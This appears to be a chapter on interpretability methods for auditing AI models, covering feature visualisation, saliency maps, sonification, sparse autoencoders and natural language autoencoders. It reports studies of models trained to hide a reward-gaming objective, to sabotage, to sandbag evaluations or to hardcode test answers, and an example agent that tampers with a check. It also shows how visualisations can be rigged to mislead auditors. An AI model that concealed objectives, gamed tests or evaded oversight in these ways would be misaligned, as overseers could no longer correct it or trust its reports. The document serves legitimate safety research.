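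InceptionV1 also contains neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected this feature but found it simple once they understood it. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No single picture could convey that mixture, which suggests that a neuron is sometimes the wrong thing to visualise. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned features, to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found further curve detectors that had not been apparent in individual neurons. These filled gaps in the known family of these detectors.

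### Testing the pictures on people

If a picture shows what a neuron responds to, a person who has seen it should be able to predict the neuron's response to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with ten participants in one experiment and 23 in another. Participants saw reference images for a set of InceptionV1 neurons that all respond to the same pattern, each at a different place in the image, and then predicted which of two new photographs would excite the set more strongly. The references were either synthetic images made by gradient ascent or photographs that excited the same neurons.

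| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---:|
| None | close to 50%, the rate for guessing |
| Synthetic images | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |

The synthetic images clearly helped, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons picked by researchers for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

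Photographs had some advantage because participants had to judge other photographs, but that seems fair, since an overseer also wants to know what a network does with ordinary inputs. A more serious limit is that each pair contained one photograph with among the highest responses and one with among the lowest. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to give participants the best possible chance. The 82% is therefore weak evidence about the moderate responses that make up most of a network's activity.

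### Pictures that have nothing to do with the network's work

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the pictures can be completely wrong. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 so that a unit that responds to feathers in photographs would produce a picture of a doughnut. The circuit classifies the input as a photograph or a synthetic image, then passes on the original feather unit's response for photographs and a doughnut unit's response for synthetic images. Gradient ascent starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph, so it only maximizes the doughnut unit's response.

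The classifier inside the circuit was right 99.49% of the time. Adding such a circuit to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Geirhos and colleagues could make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. In another network, ResNet-50, they added units that stayed inactive for photographs but responded when gradient ascent drove the activations unusually high. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

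These demonstrations require someone to deliberately alter the network. A company could do that to deceive a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether such a deception is realistic, but they conclude that an outside auditor should not rely on feature visualisation. They also tested the unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthetic cat image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats throughout the layers. They scaled the similarity between activations so that two photographs of the same category scored 1 and two of different categories scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own category. The scores rose only in the last third.

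Geirhos and colleagues conclude from this that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is too broad, because the check covered only the last-layer units of one network. Low scores in the early layers are also to be expected, since those layers detect colour and fine texture, which differ between synthetic images and photographs. But the scores stay low well into the middle layers, which is harder to explain because neurons there supposedly detect parts of objects.

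The mathematical part of their argument is that the highest point of a function reveals little about the rest of it. Two neurons that respond to brightness might both give 0 in darkness and 1 in full light, but one stays below 0.1 until the light is almost full, while the other is above 0.9 as soon as there is faint light. Gradient ascent gives the same white image for both, though one would respond weakly to a grey image and the other strongly. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong prior knowledge of the function, its extreme points can't guarantee a correct prediction even of whether the response to a new input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The pictures can still be useful in practice, as Borowski's participants showed, but an overseer has to establish their reliability by other means. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to suggest hypotheses, not to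 confirm them.

### Saliency maps and random weights

Saliency maps, another kind of picture, had already failed a simpler test. A saliency map marks the pixels of a particular photograph that mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest version uses the gradient of the score for the chosen category, and many others modify that gradient to get a cleaner image.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change drastically. Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM did. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it calculates the gradient, showed no change even when all the weights were random.

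In the maps from some other methods, the positive and negative values were scrambled almost immediately, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. These methods multiply the gradient by the brightness of each pixel. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so the result is zero whatever the network has learned, and the outline of a light object on a black background appears automatically.

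Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits when applied to them. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained network. A viewer who expects a classifier to rely on a bird's outline may take a map that traces the outline as proof that it does.

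*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this result, finding that the outcome of the random-weight test depends on the images and the task. On pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation picked out the right object and passed the modified test. This is a good reason not to dismiss a method after one failure, but it doesn't weaken the case against judging maps by eye. The test is still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of vision network, whose maps changed when the weights were made random. Passing the test rules out one serious fault but can't prove a map correct, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

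*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that current feature visualisation methods often give unrecognisable images, and it produces more understandable ones by matching the distribution of features in real photographs. Such images are easier to use, but the closer a method pushes its images towards real photographs, the more carefully someone has to check that the recognisable parts come from the neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, reports that scaled-up models are no easier to interpret from their activations. Language models pose a further problem because gradient ascent makes small changes to the input, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

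### Listening to a network

Sonification turns data into sound by an explicit rule, as a Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks. It lets people monitor a system while they look at something else. People are also good at hearing small changes in rhythm and pitch, as Perone (2019) notes in *Listening to the neural network gradient norms during training*. His program plays a sound based on the size of the gradient in each layer while a small network learns to read handwritten digits, so listeners can compare training settings by ear. A blind engineer, who had been following training by having a screen reader speak the figures, commented that the sound might give him a better intuition for what was happening.

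Other projects are closer to art. *AIive* lets users adjust a network's parameters with virtual hands and hear its error and accuracy change, and describes itself as an "artistic and intuitive way to represent AI". *Noise through to twos and sevens* (2025) is an audiovisual piece made from a network's internal data during training. In *Immersions*, Herrmann adapts feature visualisation to a network that processes music, so that people can hear the sounds its features respond to.

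*Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis* describes a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions, and a program that turns the 1,024 activations in the network's second-to-last layer into sound. The program groups the activations with k-means, the method Clio uses to group conversations, then gives each group a pitch and adds "alert" sounds for malignancy. Malignant and benign lesions sound different partly because the designers added these alerts.

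In *Deep Sensory Substitution* (2020), a network learns the rule for converting photographs of faces into sounds, and its training pushes those sounds to resemble human speech. The output would tend to sound like speech even where the differences a listener hears between syllables correspond to nothing in a face.

Most of this work consists of demonstrations. No one seems to have run an equivalent of Borowski's experiment in which listeners hear a network's activations and predict what it will do. The closest studies with listeners are of networks that classify sound. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) play back the parts of a recording that mattered to a classifier's decision, and users on average preferred these to explanations from other methods. Preference is weak evidence because a faulty saliency map can be appealing, but Paissan and colleagues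 also report better scores on measures of faithfulness. *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) studied a network that recognises emotion in voices and found that counterfactual examples and descriptive cues helped participants, but saliency explanations did not.

García-Benito (2026) argues in *What Is Sonification?* that a rule for turning data into sound can be coherent and reproducible while its scientific status remains open, until some established field supplies a way to test it. The billing agent's two activations show why. If each entry becomes a note at 200 hertz plus 400 times its value, then a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2), from the ordinary repair work, gives notes at 520, 240, 560 and 280 hertz, and b = (1.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7), from the tampering, gives 720, 440, 360 and 480. The two tunes would sound the same every time, and an overseer could learn to tell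 them apart. But the order of the entries in an activation is arbitrary, so the melody a listener would notice and remember comes from the program rather than the network. If the program played the entries of a in a different order, its leaping tune could become a steady rise from 240 to 560 hertz.

A better rule would play a single note for the direction d, which stood for interference with a check. The note would sound at 240 hertz for a and 640 hertz for b, so the overseer would hear the pitch jump when the tampering began. However, nobody can build that display without first finding d.

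## Finding a hidden objective with a learned dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that searches a model's activations for directions like d, without anyone having to specify in advance what they represent. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes the best-known test of whether a sparse autoencoder helps an overseer. Anthropic gave a model a secret objective, trained it to conceal it, and had four teams of researchers investigate the model without telling them the objective.

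### A model trained to keep a secret

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training in place of people. A reward model can have biases, and a language model that exploits them gets higher scores without giving better answers. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Anthropic taught a version of Claude about 52 fictional biases and trained it to put high scores ahead of what people wanted. Reward models supposedly favoured recipes that included chocolate, whatever the dish, and a style of naming variables that Python programmers normally avoid. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which identifies the model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, adds that the model asked for tips.

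An auditor could notice any of these habits and still miss the motive behind them all. To make the motive harder to find, Anthropic also trained the model to conceal it when asked directly. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, said that building the model took several months and required new techniques.

Three of the teams had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and samples of its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The first three teams found the objective, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the study's lead authors, told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on such audits.

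Auditors could find the hidden objective in several ways. They could have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to conceal the objective only when writing as the assistant, so the simulated user sometimes revealed it. Auditors could also search the training data by meaning rather than by exact words, which Marks later described as a good baseline for judging the other methods. Finally, they could use sparse autoencoders, which had features that became active when the model's processing involved its objective, even while it answered harmless requests.

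### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

A sparse autoencoder holds a dictionary of vectors, each as long as an activation. The dictionary usually has many more entries than an activation has numbers. The autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ m + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here m is the bias, a fixed vector used as the starting point for every activation. The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary entries, usually scaled to length 1. The weights f₁ to fₙ measure how strongly each feature is present. They are never negative, and for any one activation nearly all of them are zero.

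One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the weights. In the standard design,

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − m) + cᵢ)

where the vector wᵢ and the number cᵢ come from training. The other half, the decoder, adds up the weighted dictionary entries to give a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the bias, the dictionary and the encoder together so that the average of the following loss, over a very large number of activations, is as low as possible:

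L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part is a penalty that makes the weights sparse, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from hundreds of entries that have no meaning individually.

Suppose an autoencoder trained on the billing agent's activations has learned the bias m = (0.4, −0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Its dictionary includes d, which stood for interfering with a check, and e, which stood for billing. It rebuilds b, the activation from the tampering, as

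m + 1.10d + 0.80e = (1.35, 0.55, 0.35, 0.65)

The true activation is (1.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7). Every entry of the reconstruction is off by 0.05, so the reconstruction loss is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. The table shows what happens if the autoencoder keeps or drops d, with λ = 0.3.

| Activation | Weight on d | Weight on e | Reconstruction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a (repair work) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
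| a (repair work) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| b (tampering) | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| b (tampering) | 0 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.24 | 1.46 |

Dropping d when reconstructing a increases the error slightly but reduces the penalty by more, so the total falls. Doing the same for b makes the reconstruction much worse, so the total rises. Training therefore favours an encoder that leaves the feature at zero during repairs and activates it during tampering.

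Because the penalty grows with the size of each weight, it also shrinks the weights. The total for b is lowest with weights of 0.95 and 0.65, which are both too small. Newer designs avoid this problem. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and instead keeps the k largest weights and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU penalizes the number of active features, regardless of their size.

Nothing in this procedure mentions tampering or billing. A real autoencoder would report only that, say, entry 4,071 has a weight of 1.10.

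### How a feature gets its name

To find out what entry 4,071 represents, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of texts and reads the passages where the feature is strongest. If these show a student changing a grade, an engineer disconnecting a smoke alarm and an agent editing a test, "interfering with a check" is a reasonable name. If they all come from software projects, the researcher might wrongly settle on "software tests". Reading passages where the feature is weaker helps to tell which name is right.

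Dictionaries can have more than 100,000 entries, so language models name most of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe a common procedure. A model receives passages that cover the whole range of a feature's strength, along with some where it is inactive, and writes a description of the feature. It then receives unlabelled passages and estimates how strongly the feature responds to each. The description's score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. This resembles Borowski's test of feature visualisation, with a language model in place of the human participants.

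Averaging the scores over a whole dictionary can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which most features each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features do nearly all the reconstruction. This autoencoder would have an excellent average score. They suggest giving more weight to features that are active more often.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies the idea behind Adebayo's random-weight test of saliency maps to autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on language models with random weights often received interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on properly trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations in it, so a feature can respond specifically to one word. A high score is good evidence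 that a description fits the passages, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature for anything.

The name also makes a sparse autoencoder a conversion tool. An autoencoder may find imperceptible features too, such as the direction behind the fifty unrelated passages, but the naming model will probably give them poor descriptions and low scores. An auditor with 100,000 features to choose from is unlikely to look at them again.

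### What four teams can show

The audit showed that people can uncover an objective that a model does not disclose when asked, and that sparse autoencoders can produce relevant clues. It is much weaker evidence for the usefulness of looking inside a model. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the other team had neither. Because no team had only one of these, the comparison cannot separate the value of examining activations from the value of searching documents.

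Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail for some other reason, such as less experience, the team with the least access would still have failed in a quarter of such audits. Anthropic could not repeat the audit with the same people because they now knew the answer.

Automated auditors don't have this problem, since each run can start without any memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an AI agent that investigated the same model with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often became fixed on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were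 key to finding the objective. But Anthropic had used the same audit while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models. Anthropic later repeated the audit with agents that could read English descriptions of the model's activations.

An outside evaluator would seldom have the training data, so a tool that needs only activations could be very useful to her, provided the features it reports are not just one of many possible ways to divide up the activations.

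### Different dictionaries from the same data

If a network's features exist independently of the autoencoder, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same data in the same order. The two differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

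An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible on average. Paulo and Belrose measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They matched the features twice, once by the encoder's vectors and once by the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% in Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries.

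Training more autoencoders helped only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, an average of about 35% of the features in each dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor who trains a single autoencoder is therefore likely to miss features she would have found with a different seed.

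In the billing example, for instance, the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1), with weights 0.95 and 0.15 and added to the bias m, produce exactly the same reconstruction of b as d and e did. The first vector is the sum of d and e, so it mixes interference with billing, and neither vector stands for interference alone. The sparsity penalty gives some dictionaries a lower loss than others, but many dictionaries are local optima, which no small change would improve. The starting weights influence which of them training reaches.

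How much dictionaries disagree depends a lot on their design. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders that use the penalty in the formula above than between TopK autoencoders. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Earlier studies reported that smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. The 30% figure is a poor estimate for sparse autoencoders in general, but it comes from a larger model, which is the kind auditors mostly care about.

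Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Together, they often reflect a small region of the activation space that every autoencoder captures but divides up differently, as with the two pairs of vectors above. The disagreement between autoencoders is therefore less worrying for someone who wants a general account of how a model works. But an auditor can't assume that the feature she needs is a stable one, because a hidden objective may show up only in rare circumstances.

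Two other studies reach similar conclusions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee the same features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations, but it lets researchers check the recovered features against the true ones, which they can't do with a real model.

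Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features a model uses. The evidence supports them. Hacking relied on agreement between microscopes that work on different principles, whereas these dictionaries differ only in their random seeds and still don't all contain the same features. A feature that reappears with new seeds has passed a basic test. An auditor can still follow up a feature that doesn't, for example by adding its vector to the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

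### DeepMind's negative results and the replies

Even an arbitrary way of dividing up activations can be useful, as map grids are. In 2025, Smith and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests to a model called Gemma 2. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a single direction from examples people have labelled. To make the task hard, they tested both methods on jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking for a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

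Given one harmful and one harmless request from the new test set, the linear probe ranked the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

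The features did help to expose flaws in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of training examples responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and similar flaws, which presumably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached similar conclusions across many datasets, and found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders, but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

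Marks objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not yield a classifier that copes much better with new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that they were no longer sure a perfect autoencoder should win. One explanation they offered for their results was that "harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts. Neel Nanda, a co-author of their post, replied that this was only one of several failures that had changed his mind. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but such a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

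Nanda's case has support beyond the classification results. When the team trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probes did worse on the new jailbreaks. The autoencoders had therefore lost some of the relevant information, and this conclusion holds whether or not harmful intent is a simple concept.

Another reader of the exchange noted that a model's own notion of harm may differ slightly from the one in people's labels, a difficulty that matters more for oversight. A linear probe is trained to find the human notion because the labels define its task. An autoencoder might instead find the model's notion, which would better predict the model's behaviour but score lower on the benchmark. The reader suggested testing this by predicting what the model does later, such as whether it will refuse a request. That seems the fairer comparison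 for anyone who wants to know what a model will do, though it is only a suggestion.

Marks granted that people who had hoped for a complete and exact account of a model's thinking should lower their expectations. He was content to treat autoencoders as "fancy clustering", a more elaborate relative of the method Clio uses to group conversations. He thought they were most useful when no labelled data can isolate the process of interest. For instance, a model that reports its own beliefs and one that repeats people's beliefs back to them give the same answers whenever those beliefs agree. A critic doubted that this would often matter in practice, since the effort put into interpretability could go into collecting better examples.

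Despite their tone, the two sides agreed that an overseer who has examples of what she is looking for should train a linear probe. Nanda thought most of the promising uses of autoencoders were in discovery, where the overseer has no examples because she doesn't yet know what is wrong. He cited the audit as an inspiration.

### Later audits and plain conversation

An auditor may not need a model's activations if the model does not hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but did not train them to conceal it. An automated agent tested these and two harmless models in about 2,100 conversations each. A human auditor then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had flagged only one saboteur in its reports. Its notes on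 individual transcripts included evidence about the other two, but this got lost in its overall summaries, and the auditor recovered it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

The task is much harder when models hide what they are doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors had to find models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models themselves. They tried sparse autoencoders only after learning the answers, so the exercise cannot show whether the tool would have changed the result.

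In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run.

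With ordinary chat alone, the agent included the right behaviour among its guesses in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many text openings, which the audited model continued without any chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, tools that examine or change activations made the agent slightly worse on average.

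This is bad news for auditors who rely on internal tools, but the test put the autoencoders at a disadvantage in several ways. The company Goodfire had trained them for the original Llama model, not the altered versions. The agent saw features from only 50 general prompts, many of which may never have triggered the hidden behaviour. Another model had removed passages where the features did not share a recognisable theme, which made the output easier to read but would also have removed any feature that the network used but a reader could not interpret.

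Text completion did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs, presumably because the models continued the texts with something like those documents. If an objective arose by accident in ordinary training, the model would have no such documents to reproduce. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than about two percentage points.

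*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a better result for learned features with a different method. The method subtracts everything that a shared dictionary can rebuild from an activation, then trains a small autoencoder on what is left. In one model with a hidden instruction to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse, passages that strongly activated the resulting features mentioned the brand by name. The method ranked features by comparing prompts that brought out the behaviour with prompts that did not. In a real audit, someone would first have to suspect which prompts bring out the behaviour.

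AuditBench includes one clear success for sparse autoencoders. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. When the agent could only chat with one of these models, it identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in eight runs. With text completion, it succeeded in 15.

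In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but did not use it well. One group of models passed tests for impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected answers, much as the billing agent did. The autoencoder turned up a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but did not check whether the model was faking its test results.

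## Describing a model's internal states in English: natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation in several short paragraphs of English, whereas the label on a sparse autoencoder's feature is usually a short phrase that an auditor has to interpret in each case. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) presented the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. By then, Anthropic had used it to examine two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, before their release. Given the billing agent's activation b, an NLA might describe a programmer changing a test so that it passes. An overseer could read that description in a few seconds, but she would still need evidence that it was true of the network.

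### Earlier ways of putting activations into words

A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token it could produce next. The logit lens applies that step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there, and gives a ranked list of tokens. For b, the list might begin with "pass" and "expected". Those words would be a clue, but an honest repair could produce them as easily as tampering could.

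*LatentQA* describes a way to train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Each training example needs a correct answer, so researchers use activations whose content they partly know. For example, they might take activations from a chat in which the user told the model to discuss a paradox of quantum mechanics, and ask what the assistant will talk about. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that the oracles answer better if they first learn to reproduce a piece of text from its activations.

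This approach has two drawbacks for auditing. Researchers can write correct answers only for cases they already understand, and an auditor mostly needs help with cases they don't. An oracle can also guess from the wording of the question. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, an oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording of a question changed scores by about 10%. One oracle answered a question about bypassing electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names.

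An NLA instead learns to describe an activation well enough for another model to rebuild it. Any activation can serve as a training example, because the correct answer is the activation itself. The NLA also receives no question, so its description can include something the auditor had not thought to ask about. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed one in 2023.

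However, an NLA can describe only what a model can put into words. A model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, may be unable to name that trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would find the trigger.

### Turning an activation into text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study.

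The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. A language model normally replaces every token with a learned list of numbers before the first layer, but for the placeholder, the program uses a rescaled copy of h instead. The verbaliser then writes its description as it would any reply, picking each token partly at random, so it can describe the same activation in different ways.

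The reconstructor turns the description, z, back into an activation. It is a shortened copy of the model that stops at the layer h came from, often about two thirds of the way through. It receives z but not h or the original text. A linear map applied to its activation at the last token gives the reconstruction, ĥ.

Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

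This is the reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder, except that a piece of English takes the place of the list of weights. To report how well an NLA does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / V, where V = average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so V is the loss from always guessing the average. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

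Suppose the collection contains only the billing agent's two activations, a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2) and b = (1.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7). Their average is (1.05, 0.35, 0.65, 0.45). Both differ from it by 0.25 in every entry, so V = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If the reconstructor returns (0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) for a and (1.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) for b, the squared errors are 0.06 and 0.04, and L is their average, 0.05. The FVE is then

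1 − 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.8

Real NLAs first scale every activation to length 1, a step the example leaves out. The highest scores NLAs reached in the study were about 0.8, which still leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained. A rare property that matters greatly to an overseer could lie entirely within that fifth.

### Training on summaries, then on reconstruction

Plain copies of the model fail at this task. The verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. Anthropic therefore began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. One passage on Korean history stopped at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude's list included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbaliser learned to write such lists from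 the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

At this stage the verbaliser has only learned to imitate another model's guesses about what a network might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions to Claude lead "the witness" and introduce unknown biases. The next stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the verbaliser for the reconstructions that its descriptions make possible. Each round has four steps:

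1. The verbaliser writes a group of descriptions for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation, and the program measures the error.
3. The program adjusts the reconstructor to reduce these errors.
4. It adjusts the verbaliser so that descriptions with smaller errors become more likely.

If "a programmer edits a failing test" lets the reconstructor rebuild b with an error of 0.04, and "a document about billing" gives an error of 0.30, the verbaliser becomes more likely to mention the test. A KL penalty keeps its choice of words close to what it was at the start of this stage, so that the text stays fluent. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs in the study ended at an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

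The reward does not depend on whether a description is true, or even on whether it is in English. In early experiments without the starting summaries, some verbalisers eventually wrote garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The supervised stage and the penalty make this less likely but cannot rule it out over longer training.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a post from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested how much the starting summaries matter, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all descriptions within 100 rounds, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. In another, Claude deliberately wrote false summaries, and the NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 when it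 started from ordinary summaries. Training therefore removes useless additions much more reliably than falsehoods, at least in a small model.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing the billing agent's 800,000-token transcript would take 400 million tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For longer transcripts, an overseer has to choose which tokens to have described or sample them at random, and she may also need a transcript-reading monitor to go through the descriptions. Anthropic has released NLAs for Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can try on the website Neuronpedia.

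### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language even though the user had written only in English. In one case, a distressed user wrote that they were drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. An overseer reading the transcript would probably conclude that the mention of vodka caused the switch.

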